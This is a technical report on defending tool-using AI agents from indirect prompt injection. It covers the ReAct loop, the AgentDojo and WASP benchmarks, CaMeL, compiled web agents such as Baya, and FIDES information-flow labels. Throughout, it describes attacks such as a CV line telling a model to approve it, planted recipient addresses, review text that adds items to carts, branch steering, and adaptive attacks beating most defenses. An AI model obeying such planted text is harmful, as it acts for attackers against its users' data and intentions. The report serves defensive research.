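# Securing the ReAct loop: provenance checks, separate critics and limits on autonomy in tool-using AI agents

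## How a ReAct agent works and why the text it reads can steer it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, software functions that search the web, read a mailbox, run code or transfer money. Many agents work in a repeating cycle: the model writes some brief reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step. This cycle is called the ReAct loop, after a 2022 method whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". The loop lets the model look things up and adjust its plan as it works. But it also puts web pages and emails written by strangers into the same text as the user's request, and a language model cannot reliably tell the two apart. Someone who plants text in a web page or email can therefore change what the agent does next.

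### One run of the loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method by extending an ordinary agent that receives observations and takes actions. At step t, the agent chooses its next action based on its context, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains every observation o and action a so far. *ReAct* adds language to the list of possible actions. A piece of language that the agent produces for its own use is called a thought. A thought does not affect the outside world or return an observation, but it joins the context, where later steps can draw on it. In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues did no new training. They gave a fixed model, Google's PaLM-540B, a handful of worked examples and let it continue in the same format.

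In one of those worked examples, the question is whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after. The agent has three tools. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, "lookup" finds the next sentence containing a given phrase, and "finish" ends the task with an answer. In its first thought, the agent reduces the question to a single search, and its first action is to search for "Milhouse". The observation is the opening of the article, which covers the character's creator and voice actor but not the origin of the name. In its second thought, the agent notes the gap and decides to look up "named after". The lookup returns a sentence about Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. In its third thought, the agent concludes that the character was named after Nixon, and it calls "finish" with his name.

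The pattern has barely changed since. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) describes the same sequence of thought, action and observation, which repeats until the agent itself decides it has enough information to answer.

The ReAct method works because the agent reads outside text, so the agent can't simply stop reading it. Yao and colleagues checked 200 runs from a question-answering test by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without tools and none when it used the ReAct loop. But relying on outside text can cause failures even without an attacker. Searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23% of the ReAct failures, because a poor observation disrupted the model's reasoning and it had trouble recovering.

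In the Milhouse run, a single model reads the Wikipedia sentence, uses it to choose the next tool call, and declares the task done. Nothing else checks these steps. This report calls the model that chooses the next action the planner, whatever name a given paper uses. Because anyone can edit Wikipedia, the sentence is untrusted data, meaning content that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered. Once untrusted data enters the model's working text, that text is a tainted context, and the planner bases every later thought and action on it.

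This mattered little in 2022 because Yao and colleagues confined their agent to Wikipedia and a research copy of a shopping site, where it could not make real purchases. They warned in their ethics statement that agents with wider powers might take harmful actions. The risk is greater when an agent can take consequential actions, which are tool calls with effects outside the agent, such as sending messages, making purchases, deleting data or running code.

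### Instructions hidden in data

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, to make it act for someone other than its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter's own software passes the line to the model.

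Injected instructions can arrive in almost anything the agent reads. Microsoft (2025) lists web pages, emails, shared documents and the data that tools return, and points out that a plain text file is enough. It groups the possible harms into leaks of the user's data to the attacker and actions the user never intended, such as sending phishing links to colleagues from the user's account. Many injections do no harm, and Microsoft counts one as a vulnerability only when it affects security.

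Prompt injection is harder to prevent than SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data. David C argues that a language model offers no such separation, because it receives one stream of text and predicts the next token, or fragment of a word, from all of it. Developers can train a model to favor the user's instructions, or mark which passages are data, but the underlying system still doesn't separate the two. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

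The loop increases the risk, because an agent that reads and replans twenty times gives planted text twenty chances to take effect. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) argue in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* that each cycle of the "reasoning loop" is another opportunity for faulty logic or hijacking by malicious data, and that the errors can compound. *Breaking ReAct Agents*, an early IBM study by Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024), found that a ReAct agent seldom reconsidered an action once the action appeared in its thoughts.

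Computer security has called this kind of problem a "confused deputy" since the 1980s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on a commercial computer shared by many customers. The operators had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records. The compiler's code was not faulty. As Hardy explains it, the compiler held some authority from the operators and some from the customer, and had no way to keep them apart.

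A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. An agent with access to a mailbox can become one. Its authority to send mail comes from the user, but the idea of sending a particular message may have come from a web page, and the mail server can identify only the user's account. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. Customers could then give the compiler only files they had a right to. David C doubts that any solution of this kind will work on the model itself, calling language models "inherently confusable", and advises developers to limit the damage a confused model can do.

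### Controls around the model

Published defenses put such limits in different places. Provenance checks record the sources of each piece of data and of anything derived from it, and a provenance gate outside the model uses that record to allow or block actions. A separate critic is a component other than the planner that approves or rejects the planner's proposed action or its claim to be finished. Bounded autonomy means enforced limits on which actions an agent may take without human involvement, and on how many it may take or how long it may run. Real designs often combine these approaches. Some use security labels on data to decide when a person must approve an action, and others fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted.

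The more important difference is often whether the control relies on a model's judgment. Microsoft calls a defense probabilistic if it makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't stop every instance. Its examples include Spotlighting, which marks or transforms outside text so that the model can recognize it as data, and Prompt Shields, a trained classifier that looks for injections. A deterministic defense is a fixed rule that ordinary software enforces, and it can guarantee that a particular attack fails even if the model is fooled. For instance, Microsoft's software blocks a known trick in which the model's output includes an image link that carries the user's data to an attacker's server.

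Such a guarantee is valuable but narrow. A block on image links, for example, does not restrict an email tool. Fixed rules also cannot easily recognize an injection, and Microsoft describes deterministic detection as an open research problem. Díaz and colleagues worry that fixed rules take too little context into account and will block legitimate work, but they also consider a model's judgment too easy to manipulate to be used alone. Google and Microsoft both combine fixed rules with model judgment. David C puts more weight on fixed rules, at least for agents with tools, arguing that an attacker who controls the model can do whatever the tools allow.

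Asking the user for approval fits neither category neatly. Microsoft's Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. Software can enforce that step every time, yet the protection depends on the person noticing something is wrong. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft treats checking risky actions with the user as the last line of defense.

### How researchers score a defense

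A defense that blocked every tool call would stop every attack but leave the agent useless, so a study needs at least two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, as defined by the study. The task completion rate, which many papers call utility, is the share of the user's tasks that the agent finishes correctly. Researchers usually measure both on a shared benchmark, and two benchmarks appear often.

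*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four simulated work environments with 74 tools in total. Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In the banking environment, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The benchmark combines every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 cases.

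| AgentDojo environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Ordinary code scores each run by inspecting the state of the environment afterward, for example to check whether money was transferred or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. They report task completion both without an attack and under attack. Under attack, a case counts only if the agent finishes the user's task and the attack has no side effects. This second figure accounts for injections that disrupt the user's task without achieving the attacker's goal, which the attack success rate misses.

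AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). It is still used, now sometimes alongside a newer benchmark. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, also reports results on AgentDyn, which has longer workflows and includes third-party instructions that help with the user's task. These instructions make it a harder test of usefulness, because a defense that ignores every instruction in outside text will fail some of the tasks.

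The second benchmark, *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), tests agents that operate a web browser on working copies of GitLab, where programmers share code, and the discussion site Reddit. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who can post an issue or a comment but cannot alter the page around it. The attacker has 21 possible goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on Reddit, ranging from deleting the user's project to downvoting a post. *WASP* pairs each goal with two simple user tasks on the same site, such as leaving a comment, which makes 42 combinations. Papers count different numbers of injected texts for each combination, so their totals vary. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) has 84 test cases and *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) has 168.

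In WASP, the attack success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. Agents began to follow the planted instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and setup, but completed the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* uses the stricter standard and counts any diversion from the user's task as a successful attack. By that measure, its undefended agents failed in 14.6% to 29.2% of the GitLab cases and 36.1% to 61.1% of the Reddit cases. Counting only completed attacks could give a far lower figure for the same agents, even with no defense added.

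Low scores can have other causes besides a good defense. The agent may not be capable enough to complete the attacker's task, which is how Evtimov and colleagues explain their own low completion figures. Those figures come from models of early 2025, and a more capable agent that followed the injected instructions would presumably get further. Or the agent may never have read the planted text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can complete WASP's standard commenting task on GitLab without reading the issue description that contains the injection. The attacks also become outdated. According to *ceLLMate* (2025), WASP's fixed attacks rarely succeed from start to finish, and they become a weaker test of a defense as developers train newer models to resist injection.

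That last problem affects any benchmark with a fixed list of attacks. A real attacker can study a defense and keep trying until something works, whereas a benchmark repeats attacks written before the defense existed. Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) warned that it is very easy to build a defense that stops any particular attack but is still weak, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to the defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A near-zero attack success rate on a fixed benchmark is therefore weak evidence of protection, especially for a probabilistic defense.

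Another way to test a control that sits outside the model is to assume that the injection has already worked. *ceLLMate*, which uses rules to restrict what a browser agent can do on a website, did this on GitLab. It replaced the agent with scripts that directly attempted each of WASP's 12 attacker goals there, so the result depended only on the rules, not on whether a particular text fooled a particular model.

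## Writing the plan before reading untrusted data: CaMeL and compiled web agents

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, and the compiled web agents that followed it reverse the order of the ReAct loop by planning before reading. Their planner writes the whole plan from the user's request alone, and ordinary software then carries it out. Because the planner never reads web pages or emails, it can't take new instructions from them, but it also can't learn anything from them.

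### The dual-LLM pattern

The design grew out of a blog post by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which proposed splitting an assistant into two large language models (LLMs). A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but can't call tools, and Willison assumes an attacker may take it over at any time. A controller, made of ordinary software, passes messages between them.

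Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarize it. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and returns only a notice that it is ready. The privileged model then has the controller display $VAR2. The user sees the summary, but the privileged model receives only the variable names. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list before passing it to the privileged model.

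Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. The protection would fail if a single programming mistake let untrusted text reach the privileged model. An attacker could also use the displayed text to persuade the user to copy private data somewhere unsafe.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind identify a further problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The privileged model correctly plans to open the meeting notes, extract Bob's email address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts these details, and if someone has planted an instruction in the notes, it may return the attacker's address. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker,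 even though the plan has not changed.

This attack corrupts the data flow without changing the control flow. Control flow is which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is the movement of values through those steps, including the values the program passes to each tool. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that separating the two models protects only the control flow. Planted text can still change a value that the program may use as an email address or to choose between two branches.

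### How CaMeL carries out a request

CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", keeps the two models and adds a check on data flow. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model, which acts as the planner, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program piece by piece and records which variables each new variable came from. Every variable carries tags, called capabilities, that list its sources and who may read it. (Hardy's capabilities granted access to a file, whereas these are labels on a value.) Before each tool call, the interpreter acts as a deterministic provenance gate by comparing the tags on the inputs with a security policy for that tool.

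The request about Bob's document becomes a program of five steps.

| Step | What carries it out | Sources of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting notes | Notes tool | Notes |
| Extract the document's name | Quarantined model | Notes |
| Extract Bob's address | Quarantined model | Notes |
| Fetch the document | Drive tool | Drive, using a name from the notes |
| Send the document | Email tool, after a policy check | (no result needed) |

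Anyone able to edit the notes could have supplied the address, so the address is untrusted too. A policy might let the email tool run only if the recipient is trusted. The message then goes out without interruption if the user already trusts Bob's address, and the software can ask the user to approve the address if it is unknown. The interpreter can apply this policy using only the record that the address came from the notes, without having to recognize a planted instruction.

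The split can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's computer. The company that hosts the planner then never receives the user's emails.

The main burden is the policies. Someone has to write and maintain one for each tool, and a cautious policy will often require approval. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that people who face too many approval requests start agreeing to everything. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defense that didn't just add more AI, but he was nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

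### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't change the program's control flow by adding, removing or reordering tool calls. This holds however persuasive the planted text is, as long as the user's request is genuine and the interpreter works correctly.

CaMeL's guarantee on data flow depends on its policies. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* presents CaMeL as protection against unintended actions and data leaks, but the interpreter can stop a leak only if a policy forbids it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of how information flows through agents, includes reruns of CaMeL with the policy checks switched off. In one category of attacks, 138 of 141 succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its task completion rate collapsed. So the program and the quarantined model don't provide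 enough protection without the policies, which also account for much of the drop in task completion.

Even with good policies, an attacker can influence what the quarantined model returns. A planted sentence could make a summary false or change the answer to a yes-or-no question that the program branches on. A policy can check where the answer came from and where it is going, but not whether it is true.

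### CaMeL on AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, which is a fair description of how well it resists attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that two injections were counted as successful in the evaluation, but neither is strong evidence against the design. In one, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a document, a case that CaMeL's developers put outside their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring code wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

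Later reruns by other researchers also found that very few attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL made agents much less useful. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with its developers' code and policies on three of the four AgentDojo environments. It used both AgentDojo's fixed attack and an adaptive one, in which a second model rewrites the injection based on how often earlier versions worked. Attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8% of the time on each of five models. The table gives task completion rates without an attack for three of these models, first with no defense and then with CaMeL.

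| Model | Banking | Slack | Travel | All 57 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 43.8% → 37.5% | 81.0% → 23.8% | 60.0% → 25.0% | 63.2% → 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 93.8% → 37.5% | 95.2% → 19.0% | 80.0% → 60.0% | 89.5% → 38.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 56.3% → 43.8% | 95.2% → 23.8% | 55.0% → 55.0% | 70.2% → 40.4% |

With CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini completed 26.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.4-mini 52.6%.

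The loss is greatest in Slack, where, by Ma and colleagues' count, none of the 21 requests includes everything the agent needs. The agent always has to take something from a message or web page, such as an address or the text to post. CaMeL restricts what the agent can do with such values, which may explain the larger loss. In the travel environment, 13 of the 20 requests are fully specified, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 lost nothing.

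How much protection CaMeL adds depends on the model. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, the fixed attack succeeded in 86.7% of Slack cases without a defense and in none with CaMeL. On Claude-Haiku-4.5, it succeeded in only 0.3% of undefended cases across the three environments, so CaMeL had almost no successful attacks to prevent. A user of that model would lose 30 percentage points of task completion, mainly for protection against future attacks.

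*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for an adapted version of CaMeL in all four environments. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 29 of the 97 tasks. Both reruns come from researchers with a competing defense to promote, but two separate groups found much the same thing. Ma and some of the same colleagues developed ROPE, and the SecureClaw system completed 59 of the same 97 tasks.

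Some of CaMeL's failures come from poor tool documentation rather than its security design. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format by looking at the output, but CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles the output before any exists. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't give these formats. CaMeL's developers and the later team both had to add them to get reasonable task completion. The later paper treats this as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

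CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured token use on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. On the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. It used the most tokens of any defense in that comparison.

### When the next step is in the data

Two of AgentDojo's Slack tasks require the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a given web address. CaMeL's planner can write a program that fetches the list, but it can't write the steps that follow because CaMeL keeps the list's contents from it. It can include branches for predictable cases, but a to-do list could contain any task. If the program let a model read the list and choose tools to match, it would recreate the ReAct loop, and an attacker who edited the list could direct the agent.

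Better engineering won't remove this conflict. When a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a file, tracking where the instructions came from can't separate those the user wants followed from those an attacker planted there. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems left the same few cases unsolved, and takes this as a limit of information-flow tracking in general.

How much this matters depends on how often people make such requests. Ma and colleagues sorted benchmark tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. They found 4 of 57 AgentDojo tasks left the choice of action itself open, compared with 12 of 60 in AgentDyn, whose workflows are longer and more open-ended. They also argue that real users tend to leave details out.

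CaMeL did far worse on AgentDyn than those counts would suggest. According to Ma and colleagues, AgentDyn's developers reported that CaMeL completed no tasks with any model and let no attacks through. Open-ended tasks make up only a fifth of the benchmark, so they can't explain a complete failure. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because each environment would need its own extensive policies. Missing policies may well explain much of the failure. *AgentDyn* (2026) found a sharp drop in task completion for every defense it tested with GPT-4o.

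Other designs give up some of the separation to regain flexibility. FIDES, for example, lets the planner continue step by step while hiding untrusted results in variables. In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues included CaMeL's approach among six secure design patterns. Willison reported that they doubted any general-purpose agent could offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They thought it more productive to ask which limited agents people could build safely.

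### From named tools to mouse clicks

AgentDojo suits CaMeL because its tools have names like "send email" and predictable effects. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has only clicks and keystrokes. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting by having the planner write branches for what the screen might show, such as a cookie banner. The interpreter then chooses a branch based on a quarantined vision model's answers about the screen.

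Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. It kept up to 57% of the undefended performance of a large model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, counting a task as done if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt alone, the agent completed 28.4% of the same tasks. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The plans were also much longer than on AgentDojo, averaging 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with about 5 calls and 52 lines. Roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran.

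The control flow was still secure, but the data flow was not. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies because the same click could log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Without policies, an attacker who controls part of the screen can mislead the vision model and so push the program onto a branch that suits the attacker, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They tried two kinds of cross-checking against it, and neither was reliable. The attacker can use only actions that the planner has already written into the program, but a program with forty branches gives the attacker many options.

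### The case against ReAct on the web

*Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) argues that web agents should stop using ReAct by default because it is "insecure by design". A single shopping page can contain text from the seller, reviewers, advertisers and the site itself. An agent often can't ignore the parts written by strangers, since the user may have asked it to compare reviews. In a ReAct loop, all of that text reaches the model just before it chooses an action, usually while the agent is logged in as the user. Piet and colleagues compare this to a program that executes whatever a stranger types into it.

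They propose an alternative called compile-and-execute, or compile-then-execute, which applies CaMeL's separation to websites. A model writes a complete program for the task before it sees any live page, and ordinary software runs the program. A high-level plan isn't enough, because a model that looks at the live page to decide how to carry out each step is again exposed to malicious instructions on it. Giving a ReAct agent well-designed tools isn't enough either. An agent asked to summarize reviews might call a sound function to fetch them, read an instruction in one of the reviews, and then call another sound function that adds a product to the user's cart.

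The proposal prevents control-flow hijacking, in which planted text makes the agent do something outside the user's task. It doesn't prevent what Piet and colleagues call outcome manipulation, in which the attacker changes the result of a task without changing its steps. For instance, if a program uses a quarantined model to check whether proposed code is valid before approving it, planted text could get bad code approved, but it couldn't make the program delete the project.

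"Insecure by design" means that an agent's design can't guarantee it will resist attacks, however rarely they succeed. Claude-Haiku-4.5 resisted nearly all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks without any defense, but that doesn't guarantee it will resist new ones. A compiled program, by contrast, contains no step for an attacker's new action.

The main obstacle is that the web doesn't offer suitable tools. A planner that works in advance needs to know what every action does, but the effect of a click depends on the page, and many actions only become visible after earlier ones. Some websites provide an application programming interface (API), a set of functions that other software can call, but these are often incomplete. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites, uses forum software called Postmill as a stand-in for Reddit. Postmill's built-in API has 16 functions, which are enough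 for only 33% of the forum's 129 tasks.

Piet and colleagues went through all 860 WebArena tasks by hand to see how many need a ReAct loop and how many could be done by a program written in advance, given a complete and trustworthy API. No task needed new planning at run time. For 699 tasks (81%), a fixed program with no language model at run time would be enough. The other 161 needed a quarantined model to interpret text, for example to find the dissatisfied customers in a set of reviews.

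That count applies less well to the web as a whole, because WebArena's tasks are self-contained requests with checkable answers. The benchmark includes nothing like "read my emails and complete all the action items", which Piet and colleagues give as an example of a task their design can't support. AgentDojo and AgentDyn do include such tasks. The count also shows only that a program could exist, since nobody ran an agent.

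### Baya, a working compiled agent

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built such an agent, called Baya. Several of them also worked on the position paper. For each of four WebArena sites (GitLab, a shop, the shop's administration pages and Postmill), they studied the existing API, corrected its documentation and looked for things a person could do on the site but not through the API. They filled those gaps by hand with small scripts that operate a browser in the background. The planner gets the API calls and browser scripts as a single set of functions and doesn't need to distinguish between them.

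Every function has a written contract that states its inputs and outputs, what must be true before the program calls it, what it changes on the site and which errors it can return. A product search, for example, returns a list of records with fields such as name, price and rating, and changes nothing. The contracts include details missing from the sites' documentation. The shop's documentation lists product options as optional, but adding a shirt to the cart fails unless the program specifies a size and color.

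Baya then handles a request as follows.

1. A coding agent in a sandbox, with no access to the network or the user's passwords, searches the list of functions and reads the contracts it needs. (GitLab alone has 1,028 functions, too many to load at once.)
2. It writes a Python program for the task and tests it against simulated responses.
3. A separate process, which does have the user's login, runs the program on the live site.
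4. If the program fails, the coding agent receives the old program and a restricted error message, and can try again up to three times.

The last step restores some of the ability to react. If an error shows that the program left out a required quantity, the coding agent can add it. But an error message that quoted a product review would carry untrusted text to the planner. Chow and colleagues therefore require that error messages contain nothing from the site's content. They treat any function that breaks this rule as outside their threat model, so Baya's security depends on whoever writes the functions following it every time.

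A program can also call a quarantined model to interpret text, but only 11 of 627 programs did so when they ran. In the rest, no language model read the site's content, so injected instructions had no model to influence.

### Baya's results

Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two ReAct agents on 581 WebArena tasks. One used only a browser, while the other could also call the same functions as Baya and had the same guidance about each site.

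| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 81.9% | 78.5% | 72.8% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |
| ReAct, browser and functions | 59.0% | 70.7% | 70.4% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| ReAct, browser only | 52.3% | 50.9% | 62.0% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |

Security designs rarely raise the task completion rate, and planning ahead is probably not the only reason Baya did. An earlier version of Baya had the same separation but wrote its plans as structured lists of function calls instead of Python. Across the three models, it completed about 59% of the tasks, below the 66.7% average of the ReAct agent with the same functions. Much of Baya's advantage therefore seems to come from letting models write code, which they do well. Baya also worked through full coding tools such as Claude Code and could retry a failed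 program, while the ReAct agents called the models directly and had to stop after 30 steps. Baya's developers had also built the functions with these four sites in mind.

The advantage also varied by site. On Postmill, Baya beat both ReAct agents by at least 39.6 percentage points with every model. On the shop's administration pages, the ReAct agent with functions beat Baya with two of the three models. Chow and colleagues point out that some jobs are easier to do on the page than in a program. A person can reorder an item with one button, whereas a program has to find the customer's old order, create a new cart, add the item, fill in the shipping and billing details and submit the order.

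The security test used 84 cases from WASP, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in place of GPT-5.6 Luna. No injection had any effect on Baya. The headline figures for the ReAct agents, 25.5% with the browser only and 16.2% with functions, count cases in which the agent began to follow the planted instructions. Attacks that achieved their goal were almost as rare for ReAct as for Baya, with a rate of zero in every combination of model and site except DeepSeek with functions on Postmill, where it was 5.6%. WASP's attacks also predate Baya, so they were not designed to defeat it. Baya's structure is a better argument for its security than this test, which mostly confirms that the structure works as intended.

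In those tests, Baya was sometimes much less useful than ReAct. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Postmill, it completed 61.1% of the users' tasks, compared with 91.7% and 100% for the two ReAct agents, neither of which completed any attack.

Baya cost about twice as much per task as the ReAct agent with functions and took nearly four times as long. It was cheaper than Untrusted Content Masking, a browser agent that hides untrusted parts of the page from its planner, which cost $4.01 and took 469 seconds per task. Baya also completed more tasks on GitLab (92.9% against 75.3%), the only site where Chow and colleagues could compare the two. The cost would fall if an agent could reuse programs for common jobs. These figures exclude the work of building the functions for each site and repairing them when the site changes.

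### Where the ReAct loop still does better

A ReAct agent can recover from problems that nobody planned for. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for furniture but types "furnture". A compiled program may search for the misspelled word, find nothing and stop, whereas a ReAct agent would see the empty result and correct the spelling. A search for "COVID location tracker" can fail in the same way if the project's description leaves out the word "tracker". A careful planner could prepare for either problem, but only if it anticipated the problem when writing the program.

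According to both Berkeley papers, ReAct remains the better choice for sites that change often, tasks where the agent has to explore before it can plan, and jobs that span many websites. These are large exceptions, since people often use an agent because they don't know where the answer is, and most websites have no hand-built set of functions. Chow and colleagues excluded all 31 of WebArena's multi-site tasks from their tests, so Baya's results don't cover that kind of work.

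Piet and colleagues suggest using compiled programs by default and keeping a restricted ReAct loop for the exceptions. If the software silently switched to an ordinary ReAct agent whenever a program failed, an attacker could force the switch by making the program fail. They propose that the software instead stop and report the error, write a new program using only trusted error codes and the user's clarification, or ask the user before starting a ReAct loop with reduced powers, such as read-only access. Baya rewrites failed programs from restricted error messages but has no ReAct mode to fall back on.

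## Labels on data that decide when a person must approve: FIDES and Prudentia

CaMeL's planner never sees untrusted data, so it can't adapt to what the data contains. FIDES and Prudentia, two designs from Microsoft researchers, keep the ReAct loop and let the planner read untrusted data when it needs to. After reading such data, the planner needs a person's approval for most consequential actions. Ordinary software enforces this by labeling data and checking the labels before each tool call.

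### What the labels record

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) introduced FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Information-flow control is a method from the 1970s for tracking where data came from and where it may go. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, T (trusted) or U (untrusted), and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. The simplest confidentiality labels are L (low, meaning public) and H (high, meaning secret), but a label can also list the permitted readers.

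When a tool or model produces output from several sources, the software gives the output the most restrictive combination of their labels. This operation is called the join, written ⊔. A mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted (T ⊔ U = U), and a mixture of public and secret data is secret (L ⊔ H = H). For lists of readers, the join is the overlap. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

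Microsoft's developer article *Information-flow control* gives an example in which Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered emails. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures, and another is from Marco, who isn't allowed to see those figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, any reply it writes carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software won't let the agent send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out. The label prevents an ordinary leak here, even though there is no attacker.

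The software can't tell which parts of its context a language model used, so the join rule labels the model's output as if every part had mattered. Alex's agent would need approval even to send Marco a reply about lunch. Researchers call this over-tainting, and the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists relaxing labels safely as an open problem. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which uses FIDES as a baseline for its own tracking system, describes FIDES as treating any path from a source to a tool call as strong evidence of influence. Costa and colleagues mention a possible remedy, estimating which messages influenced an output and regenerating it from those alone, but they left it out of FIDES for simplicity.

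### The two policies

A provenance gate compares the labels on each proposed tool call with a policy for that tool. Two policies do most of the work.

- **Trusted action:** the agent may make the call only if the planner chose it in a trusted context. The policy can also require particular arguments to be trusted. For an email tool, it might demand a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message.
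- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

In the formal version, a call to tool f with arguments a₁, …, aₙ has a label ℓ for the context in which the planner chose it and a label ℓᵢ for each argument. The policy sets upper limits on these labels, π for ℓ and πᵢ for each ℓᵢ. The call passes if ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i, where ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than". For a trusted action, π requires integrity T and allows any level of confidentiality. The policy sets no limits for tools without important side effects, such as a calendar lookup, so calls to them always pass.

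Under the permitted-flow policy, a prompt injection could still make the agent send a message, but only to people already allowed to read what it contains. The trusted-action policy prevents planted text from triggering a tool call, but it lets the agent share secrets when the context is trusted, on the assumption that the user wanted this.

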